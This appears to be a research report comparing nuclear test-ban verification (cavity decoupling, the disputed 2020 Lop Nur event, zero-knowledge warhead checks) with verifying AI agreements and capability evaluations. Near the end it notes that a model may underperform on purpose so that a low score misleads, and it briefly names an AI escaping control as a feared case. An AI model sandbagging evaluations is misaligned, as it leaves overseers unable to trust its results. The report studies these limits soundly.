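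The highest factor on record, about 70, came from a 380-tonne test that the United States conducted in 1966 in a salt cavity left by an earlier, much larger nuclear explosion. Ten years later the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity with a radius of 37 metres, big enough to fully muffle only about 3 kilotons. The factor was about 15, the magnitude was about 4.1, and instruments as far away as Canada recorded the waves. Kitov writes that the Soviet Union hid a cavity test at Azgir, apparently this one, from all foreign seismic stations, but the Academy's account is more specific and probably more reliable.

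The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield. The Academy calculates that a one-kiloton test in salt, a kilometre down, requires a sphere with a radius of 25 metres. Its walls cover about 8,000 square metres and must hold gas at 150 times atmospheric pressure. For ten kilotons, the radius would be 54 metres, and the builders would have to remove about 650,000 cubic metres of salt without anyone noticing. A state hiding AI chips would similarly have to hide the building that houses them and their power supply.

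Thick salt deposits are rare, and nobody has tried a nuclear cavity test in hard rock. A 2012 National Academies report, cited by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock. Tunnels are easier to dig than spherical cavities, but chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities have achieved factors of only about 5 to 10, according to Kitov. Hard rock is also full of cracks that can let high-pressure gas escape. A cavity weakens the seismic waves but doesn't reduce the amount of radioactive material, so a leak could expose the test even if the seismic waves were too weak to detect. Russian papers report that every underground test at Novaya Zemlya released radioactivity, as did about half of those at Semipalatinsk.

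Multiplying a 100-tonne threshold by 70 would suggest that a state could hide a 7-kiloton test. The Academy rejected that figure as implausible because the state would have to solve all these problems at once and also evade satellites, spies and earthquake monitors outside the treaty network. It concluded that nobody could reliably hide a cavity test of more than one or two kilotons.

A mine blast could also hide a nuclear test. The blast's staggered charges produce weaker waves than a single explosion of the same total size, so a nuclear device without a cavity would have to stay below about a tenth of the blast's total yield. The CTBT asks its members to voluntarily report single chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more.

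Governments are still working to improve their detection of muffled nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground for this purpose, as Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

### What a small test is worth

The importance of a detection gap below 500 tonnes depends on what a state could gain from a test that small. According to the 2012 report, tests under 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and with simple low-yield fission devices. With tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton, a state could improve its implosion designs and prove that a compact weapon works.

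These gains would go mainly to states that already know a lot about nuclear weapons, since a beginner would struggle to design such a test and keep it hidden. China has declared only 45 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. SWP argues that China would therefore learn more from each additional test. But a weapons programme would often need several tests, and each one adds another chance of discovery.

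The IMS's designers informally aimed to detect tests of about one kiloton, and the network can detect smaller ones. But the treaty sets no minimum size, and the United States reads it as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction. A state can therefore break the ban with a test far too small for the network to detect. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, suggest that if Washington insists on testing again, the nuclear powers could narrow this gap by permitting very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and monitoring them openly. They concede that this might weaken the general norm against testing.

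### The two events of 22 June 2020

The US accusation came in two stages. On 6 February 2026, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, said at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and tried to hide it by decoupling. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its CTBT obligations.

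On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away, at 09:18 UTC on the day of the alleged test. He saw very little chance that it was anything other than a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

China called the accusation groundless. A foreign ministry spokesman said on 11 February that Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October. The ministry repeated its denial two weeks later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026).

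According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, US officials attributed the signal to a primary station of the IMS, not to a secret American sensor. IMS data go to every signatory, so the dispute is about what caused the signal.

On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO said in its first statement that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. In a second statement on 17 February, it reported two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO did not mention the two events in its first statement.

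The two statements are compatible, because a signal can be present in the recordings without meeting the requirements for inclusion in the IDC's bulletin. Kitov found only one bulletin event in the region between 21 and 23 June, with a magnitude of 3.87 at 10:38 UTC. It was too strong to be the alleged test and came 80 minutes too late. The US Geological Survey listed an earthquake at apparently the same time, about 200 kilometres from the test site.

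Seismologists at NORSAR, which is independent of both governments, found strong P waves and weak S waves, as an explosion would produce. But a small earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and NORSAR had good data only from the station in Kazakhstan. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology work, told NPR that it could neither confirm nor deny a test.

A single station also gives a poor location. The coordinates in the CTBTO's second statement put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi calculates that both were more than 100 kilometres from the test site. But SWP places the source beneath Lop Nur and suggests that the first signal was a muffled explosion and the second was the collapse of its cavity. If so, both signals came from the same spot and the CTBTO's locations are badly wrong. Errors that large are possible with such weak signals, but a theory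 that depends on them is not strong evidence of a test. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive.

The yield is just as uncertain. This table starts with the Academy's range for magnitude 2.75 and multiplies it by the decoupling factors for hard rock and salt.

| Assumption about the alleged test | Yield implied by magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|
| Packed into hard rock, no cavity | 5–22 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock, factor 20 | 100–440 tonnes |
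| Cavity in hard rock, factor 40 | 200–880 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt, factor 70 | 350–1,540 tonnes |

Other estimates are similar. Osugi cites a NORSAR figure of 3 to 15 tonnes without a cavity, and SWP estimates 200 to 400 tonnes with one. Sources also disagree about the type of rock at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as a salt lake suited to decoupling, whereas Liang notes that China's past tests there took place in granite or other rock.

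Kitov searched the recordings again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that resemble those of earlier events, and found 30 possible events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the working day, so Kitov suspects mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed the list. The method works only near events that the IDC has already recorded, and Kitov's 76 reference events include none of China's declared nuclear tests, because the bulletin they came from began after the last one, in 1996. Liang cites two experts at a US weapons laboratory who say the network might detect a new explosion of a few tonnes if its signals could be compared with recordings of old nuclear tests at the same site.

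Other kinds of evidence didn't settle the question either. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. That doesn't rule out a test in another part of the site, or one that left no marks on the surface. Nobody has publicly reported detecting radioactive gas from the event. The United States may have more evidence, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it does.

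A larger event near Lop Nur on 27 February 2022, of magnitude 4.8, gave seismologists much more data, and stations across central Asia and in Alaska recorded it well. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared the recordings with older ones and found that the event resembled earlier earthquakes more than nuclear tests. An event of magnitude 2.75 produces waves about a hundred times weaker at the same distance.

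### Asking questions and sending inspectors

The CTBT lets members pursue suspicions that the sensors can't resolve. A member can ask another member to explain an event, either directly or through the organisation, and the other must answer within 48 hours. Any member can also request an on-site inspection, whether or not it has asked for an explanation first, and can base the request on IMS data, its own intelligence or both.

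The 51-member Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. The inspectors should arrive within six days of the request. They may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction, for up to 60 days, and the Council can add 70 more. They look for aftershocks, disturbed ground and traces of radioactive material too weak to measure from a distance. They can also drill if the Council approves.

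These rules would have been hard to apply to the events of June 2020. Two points 59 kilometres apart don't fit in one inspection area, and the test site lies outside an area drawn around either of them. The accuser would have had to persuade 30 governments with recordings from one station, and the Academy doubted that a single station would be enough to justify an inspection.

The inspectors would also have needed to arrive before any xenon decayed. The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the event, far too late for that, so inspectors would have had to find the cavity itself.

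For now, no government can use either procedure. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Egypt. The nine include both the accuser and the accused in the 2020 dispute, so both are helping to block inspections. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify a ban in Russia and China. CTBTO head Robert Floyd told reporters in April 2026 that none of the nine was likely to move alone, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

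Two governments could still arrange visits between themselves. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to its Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had already failed to agree on inspections in 1963. Seismologists at the time could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both governments accepted that a complete ban would require some on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while Washington asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the treaty's wording.

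In Daley's account, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology, and every extra visit that reassured one side also gave it another chance to spy on the other. The talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could check on the other with its own sensors, but left underground tests legal.

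## What carries over from the test ban to AI

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions, and its sensors are built to detect them, not to measure what a country's weapons can do. A nuclear power can improve its warheads through calculation and laboratory work without the network recording anything. The nearest AI counterpart is therefore a claim about whether an event happened, such as "we have not trained a model with more than 10^27 operations". The test-ban system has no way to check claims about ability, such as a claim that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen. Some parts of the system are still useful for AI.

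| Part of the test-ban system | Closest AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that crosses borders | Visible data centres; answers from released models | Barely |
| Sensors on a rival's soil | Monitoring devices in data centres | Partly |
| Signed data | Signed test results | Yes |
| Common data centre | Joint office for declarations and results | Partly |
| Stated detection threshold | Limit on training compute | For compute, not for ability |
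| Judgement left to states | The same | Yes, but with less evidence |
| Inspection on demand | Visits to data centres | For hardware, hardly for models |

### The missing signal

Exploding a new nuclear device to test it produces seismic waves that no government can stop at its border. But an AI developer can find out what a new model does by running it on a few machines indoors. The result is text on a screen, which nobody outside the building can record, and a model that isn't running produces no signal at all.

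Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power lines, but a rival can't tell from them what a model has learned. Released models are easier to study because a foreign government can open an account and ask them questions. It can't do this with models a developer keeps to itself.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) identifies the same gap. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do by studying its weights, but they can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

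### Sensors, signatures and a shared office

A seismometer in Lanzhou records ground motion, which reveals few secrets. A monitoring device in a Chinese data centre would sit next to model weights, customers' data and perhaps military work, so Beijing would have far more reason to refuse it. The device would also lack the backup that foreign stations give the seismic network, because no station abroad records a training run.

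The two sides might not trust each other's chips either. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposal that avoids this problem by copying data-centre traffic with an optical splitter, which has no electronics.

Digital signatures carry over almost unchanged, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the data describe. A chip can sign a test score just as a seismic station signs its readings. Their weakness carries over too, since the signature on a score will still be valid if the prover loads a weaker model. An AI test would also need encryption, which seismic readings don't, to keep the verifier's questions from the prover.

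The test ban's data centre sends every member the same recordings, so any government can repeat the analysis. The full record of an AI test is harder to share because it would reveal the questions, and in a test about pathogens the correct answers would themselves be dangerous. A joint AI office could probably share little more than scores, and governments would have to trust its analysis.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, is a closer model for AI than the test ban because it keeps states' declarations confidential. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. The paper rates a public database of news, patents and company announcements as highly feasible because nobody's consent is needed to build one. It gives confidential lists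 of the hardware in each data centre a low feasibility rating because no organisation has the power to demand them.

### Thresholds, judgement and inspections

The test-ban network has a known detection threshold, measured in tonnes of TNT. A treaty could set a similar limit on training compute, which also has agreed units. Ability has no agreed unit, and a model's score depends on how testers elicit its abilities, so they can't yet state the smallest ability they would detect nine times out of ten. Unlike a threshold in tonnes of TNT, a compute limit also becomes outdated, because better training methods will get more ability out of the same number of operations.

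American and Chinese testers could at least practise together by separately examining the same model with published weights and comparing their results, much as the test ban's Group of Scientific Experts practised on earthquakes. Daley cites the group as evidence that shared technical work can come before political agreement, but its work took two decades. Daley thinks an AI counterpart would need short, repeated exercises, perhaps unofficial ones at first.

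The test ban treaty leaves each government to judge what happened, and the United States and China would surely insist on the same for AI. However, they would have less evidence to go on. Governments can examine seismic recordings and argue about the shape of a wave, but if an AI test reports only "pass", they can only decide whether to trust the equipment that produced the result.

Inspectors at a suspected test site look for traces that are hard to remove, such as a cavity or radioactive gas. But a developer can copy a model to another site and delete the original before inspectors arrive. The chips would still be there to count, so inspectors would learn more about a state's hardware than about its models.

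### Why reassuring access is also dangerous

The difference between a seismometer and a device in a data centre illustrates a general problem in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states seldom agree to limit weapons even when both sides would save money. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere, so fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation. But the inspectors would also see things a rival could use against the state, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

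They model a state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out their discount for future gains, a deal can deter secret arming if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheater gains from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is also the most the monitor can offer for good behaviour and withdraw as punishment.

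Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. The condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so the monitor must notice at least a third of attempts. If *G* doubles to 100 and nothing else changes, the monitor must notice 89 per cent. A state that expects a better AI model to give it a decisive lead has a very large *G*, so its rival would need to be almost certain of catching it.

More access raises τ, and if that were its only effect, the two sides could always find a deal. But access can also give the monitor an advantage in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, the monitor would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of access is both enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe.

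Coe and Vaynman use this to explain which agreements states reached between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open docks, where spies could see them, so the naval powers could limit them without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required factory visits, because a civilian plant could switch to making bombers. Britain refused such visits, partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A country that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

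Iraq shows how a rival can misread a refusal. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, a state that won't let a rival test its model may be hiding a dangerous ability or only protecting the model.

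The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. At one missile factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

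The test-ban network largely avoids the trade-off between verifying a claim and protecting secrets, because it can detect the waves from an explosion without access to the weapon's design. The trade-off is severe for AI evaluations because the model being tested is itself the secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off among the main challenges for AI agreements, along with the burden of proving a negative.

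### Declaring large training runs

Daley applies the argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run office would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access if the two didn't match.

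The agreement would give each side warning of the other's next large model without limiting what either could build. That warning might spare a side an expensive emergency effort to catch up. Daley concedes that the bargain appeals to the leader only if a small lead is unlikely to become permanent. A state that expects to win outright would be giving away its advantage.

A training cluster is easy to spot, but monitoring it could reveal other secrets. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how a technology's civilian uses affect agreements to control its military uses. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold valuable trade secrets. A training cluster is as visible as a silo but has many uses, like a fermenter. Monitors who checked one training run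 could also learn how fast a country can gather chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

Better analysis lets a rival infer more from verification data. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if the rival combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use. The rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better AI, so a state has to consider everything its rival might ever infer from them.

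Daley's third concern is that technical evidence alone can't settle how much verification is enough. Setting off a nuclear explosion in a cavity can help hide it. During the test-ban debates, opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how many things could go wrong. A compute limit would raise similar questions, such as how large an undeclared run monitors must catch, how quickly, and how to count a run split between several companies.

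Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. Suppose China fears that American analysts will learn too much, so it provides less data. The United States would then be less certain that China is complying, and critics in Congress would use that doubt to demand more access. Those demands would make China more afraid of spying and even more reluctant to share data.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitors collect the answer about compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected state can check what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. The loop is a prediction, since no such agreement exists. In the INF talks, by contrast, narrower inspections and a better sensor led to a deal. But that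 sensor's task was easier, because missiles of the wrong type had a measurable physical difference.

The agreement would also leave capability claims unverified. A more efficient training method could produce a stronger model below the limit, and a developer can improve an existing model's results by spending more compute on each answer. Monitors would also need to discover a forbidden run before someone copies the finished model. Otherwise, the rival would learn of the run too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

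### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, nuclear policy specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA looks within a state for civilian nuclear material diverted to weapons. In arms control, states agree on limits and then judge each other's behaviour. Checking how a company uses its AI chips resembles the IAEA's work, while checking a rival government's claim about its AI resembles arms control. A tool that suits one may not suit the other, because an agency can report on one company to many governments, but two rivals have to convince each other.

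Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification around the worst case. The more destructive a technology is, the harder governments find it to dismiss unlikely dangers, and American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. The corresponding fears in AI are that a superintelligence escapes control or that a rival crosses a decisive threshold first. The seven-kiloton figure for a hidden nuclear test, which the National Academy of Sciences rejected, also came from worst-case reasoning. An AI agreement that had to rule out every conceivable hidden model would fail in the same way.

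They expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were with nuclear weapons. They still want technical work to start before governments show interest, and they propose an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts.

Other critics have a more fundamental objection to the comparison. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a "general-purpose enabling capability". In its view, the real contest is over compute, chip factories, talent and energy, which arms control was not designed to handle. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, cited by Fujimoto and Benz, point to three further differences: private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nuclear rivals also came to accept that neither could win a nuclear war. If a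 lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leader would have no similar reason to hold back.

These objections are strong against copying Cold War bargains but weaker against borrowing particular tools. No sensor will persuade the leading state to share information if it expects to win. But verifying the test ban doesn't require counting weapons, and chips and energy are physical, so a rival can try to measure them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, already looked to nuclear agreements for lessons on large-scale AI development. Panda and McKeon criticise the analogy but consider verification one of the places where it helps.

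LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, favours borrowing the less intrusive parts of arms control, such as monitoring requirements. These might be acceptable to both sides, but they would do little to expose a rival lying about what its models can do.

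### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Part of nuclear arms control does deal with an object that inspectors may not examine. American and Russian treaties have limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can tally by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty covering stored warheads would require a way to tell whether a sealed container held a real warhead. Otherwise a state could hand over fakes for dismantling and keep its weapons. Inspectors would have to make this check without learning the warhead's design.

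*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes the two usual approaches to verifying warheads. In the attribute approach, the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead must have, and a machine reports whether the object has them. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002, checked for the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and a mix of isotopes within set limits. Once the inspected country knows the limits, it also knows exactly which fakes will pass.

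In the template approach, the machine compares the object's radiation fingerprint with that of a warhead the inspector already accepts as genuine. This method is harder to fool, but the fingerprint is highly secret.

A capability test resembles an attribute measurement of a warhead, and a prover that knows the pass mark can train its model to score just below it. Checking that two models are the same resembles template matching. Hashes make this much easier than it is with warheads, because copies of a file are identical, while warheads of the same type differ slightly. But in both cases, a match is useful only if the inspector had good reason to trust the first object.

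The usual way to protect the secret is an information barrier. The machine takes the full measurement, analyses it out of sight, and shows a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure. The host must be sure that the machine doesn't leak the secret, for instance through a hidden memory chip. The inspector must be sure that the green light reflects a real measurement and not a hidden switch. Specialists call the first check certification and the second authentication.

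These needs conflict because the host will suspect a spying device if the inspector brings the machine, and the inspector will suspect tampering if the host stores it between visits. Opening the machine after use might satisfy the inspector, but it could also reveal the secret measurement. Secure enclaves are information barriers for AI, and MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that met a similar difficulty because the parties could not inspect all the code.

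### The neutron method, step by step

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. Their method, published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), borrows an idea from mathematics: proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. They detail the procedure in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*.

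1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead from a deployed missile, on the assumption that a state wouldn't rely on fakes there. Both sides guard it on the way to the test site, where the host presents it and the test item in sealed containers.

2. A machine fires neutrons at each container, and detectors behind it count those that get through. The detectors hold tiny drops of liquid that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They contain no electronics that anyone could tamper with.

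3. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles that a detector would show with nothing in the way, say 1,000. The inspector then announces the angles and detector positions to be used.

4. The host knows the warhead's design and can predict the count at each position. If 400 bubbles should form behind the warhead, the host secretly puts 600 in the detector beforehand. The host prepares two such detectors for each position and covers them so that the inspector can't see the bubbles.

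5. For each pair, the inspector chooses which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test item.

6. After the exposure, the inspector counts the bubbles. Behind two identical warheads, both detectors should show about 1,000, which the inspector already knew.

A fake might let through enough neutrons to form 500 bubbles instead of 400. With the 600 already in the detector, the total would be 1,100 instead of 1,000. Random variation is about √1,000, or 32, so a result from one detector would strongly suggest a fake, and results from several would make the difference clear.

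The host could try to hide this by putting only 500 bubbles in the detector meant for the fake. But the inspector might place that detector behind the reference warhead, where it would reach 900, and the other detector behind the fake, where it would reach 1,100. The host has a one-in-two chance of guessing the placement correctly, so its chance of going undetected for five rounds is (½)⁵, or about 3 per cent. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after the fifth round.

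Random variation could also reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in the detector every time, only the other 400 would vary, by about √400, or 20. An inspector who saw that variation could work out the 400. The host therefore uses neutrons to create the 600 bubbles too, so that their number also varies randomly and the total always varies by about √1,000, or 32.

### How far the equipment has got

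In computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues tested a British test object made of rings of tungsten and other materials, and fakes in which lead replaced the tungsten. They set the test so that 5 per cent of genuine objects would fail and need a second measurement. With 60 to 150 detectors, depending on the statistical method, fewer than 1 per cent of the fakes passed.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version of such a system. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a cover and measured them with seven detectors. The matching arrangement gave the expected flat result, and three of the four altered arrangements stood out clearly. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was less obvious, since chance alone would produce a result like it about once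 in 77 tries. The team used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States note in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that, in practice, the method keeps the secret only when the test succeeds. If an honest host places a genuine warhead slightly out of line, its edges may appear in the counts. If the neutron source fails to start, the inspector will see exactly what the host put in the detectors. Even showing that the equipment rejects a fake could leak information. They suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles to hide where each count came from, though some information might still escape.

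A match between two objects doesn't prove that either is a warhead, since two empty containers would also match. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead that is known to be genuine, and someone must guard it between inspections. Princeton University describes an alternative in which the inspector adds objects taken from several deployed missiles to the comparison. If some of those are real and every object matches, all of them are real.

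Later work has tried to ease the conflict over who supplies the equipment. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes the detectors and records how each one scatters laser light, so that the inspector can recognise a substitute. The host can pick some at random and break them open to look for hidden parts. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* concludes that, after decades of research, nobody has fully worked out the best way to authenticate a warhead while keeping its design secret.

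No treaty has used an information barrier or the neutron method to confirm that an object is a warhead. INF inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, as Fujimoto and Benz describe, but this showed only which missile was present. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), nothing has replaced it.

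## What a capability test can show

An information barrier reduces a secret measurement to a pass or a fail, so the result can only be as reliable as the measurement. For an AI model, the measurement is an evaluation, which can miss a weak ability just as a seismic network can miss a small explosion. Testers can calculate part of the detection threshold from the number of tasks they set, but the rest depends on elicitation, or how well they draw out the model's abilities, for which they have no formula.

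### Why a failure proves little

Success on a new task shows that a model has an ability, but failure can have many causes, some unrelated to the model.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case. SecEval, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, limits each answer to five tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The service running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 questions produced an error message instead of an answer. The scoring software searched the error messages for the letters A to D and gave the model 0.3 per cent. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 per cent.

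People look for a fault when a test score is 0.3 per cent, but they might not notice a missing tool that lowered a score from 81 to 60.

Refusals can also look like inability. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) tested second versions of three Claude models because the first ones had refused so many questions. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in particular, so a model that knows a lot about pathogens may score as if it knew nothing. A model may also underperform on purpose, or its developer may cause it to, so a low score is weaker evidence when either has a reason to produce one.

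### What a hundred failures rule out

Suppose a model attempts 100 independent tasks of the same kind and fails them all. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, the verifier sets that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A model that fails all 100 tasks in a test might still succeed up to about 3 per cent of the time. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of failures. A thousand failures lower it to 0.3 per cent, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures. By the seismologists' 90 per cent standard, a test of 100 tasks has a detection threshold of 2.3 per cent, because a model with that success rate would succeed at least once in nine out of ten such tests.

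Such low rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At 3 per cent per try, it is about 95 per cent. So even after 100 failed tries, an attacker who makes 100 more could be almost certain to succeed at least once.

Both calculations assume that the results are independent. If the 100 tasks are ten problems, each in ten slightly different wordings, the result is closer to ten failures, which would allow a true rate of up to 26 per cent. Repeated tries can mislead in the opposite direction. A model that always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others also averages 1 per cent, but more tries would not improve its results.

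Repeated attempts help only attackers who can start afresh and recognise success. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts software that an attacker can study on their own computer with a login page that locks after several wrong passwords. The attacker can repeat an attack on the software without limit, but may get only one attack on the login page. A hacker also knows at once whether a break-in worked, whereas someone with 100 different recipes for a pathogen would have no quick way to check whether any of them worked.

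Small tests also make it hard to rank high-scoring models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), 14 models attempted 25 difficult engineering problems. A score of 23 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate from 75 to 98 per cent, so the test could not rank the seven models that solved between 22 and 25.

### How much elicitation changes the score

Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a Chinese model with published weights, and software that lets the model run commands and see the results. The main test was 36 puzzles from a hacking contest for high-school students, each solved by finding a hidden piece of text.

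Researchers tried five ways to raise an agent's test score. They let the agent make more attempts, take more steps in each attempt, rewrite its own prompt after a failure, or redesign the sequence of steps it followed. They also trained the model further on its own successful solutions to other puzzles. With a limit of eight hours on a single H100 chip, they raised the score by more than 40 per cent relative to the starting point, which would turn a score of 50 per cent into more than 70 per cent.

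Results for one fairly small model on 36 puzzles don't give testers a correction factor they could apply elsewhere. A model that already solves nearly everything has less room to improve, and a government could use far more than eight chip-hours. But the experiment shows how little computing it can take to beat a score that the first tester thought was final.

For repeated attempts, the team used a standard measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, then

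pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose 3 of 12 attempts succeed. The model's pass@1 is 25 per cent, but its pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75 per cent. Wei and colleagues found that the score kept rising with more attempts and more steps, though by less each time.

Published safety tests have used different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 10 for a government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's own test of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So two states that each reported a score of 20 per cent might mean different things.

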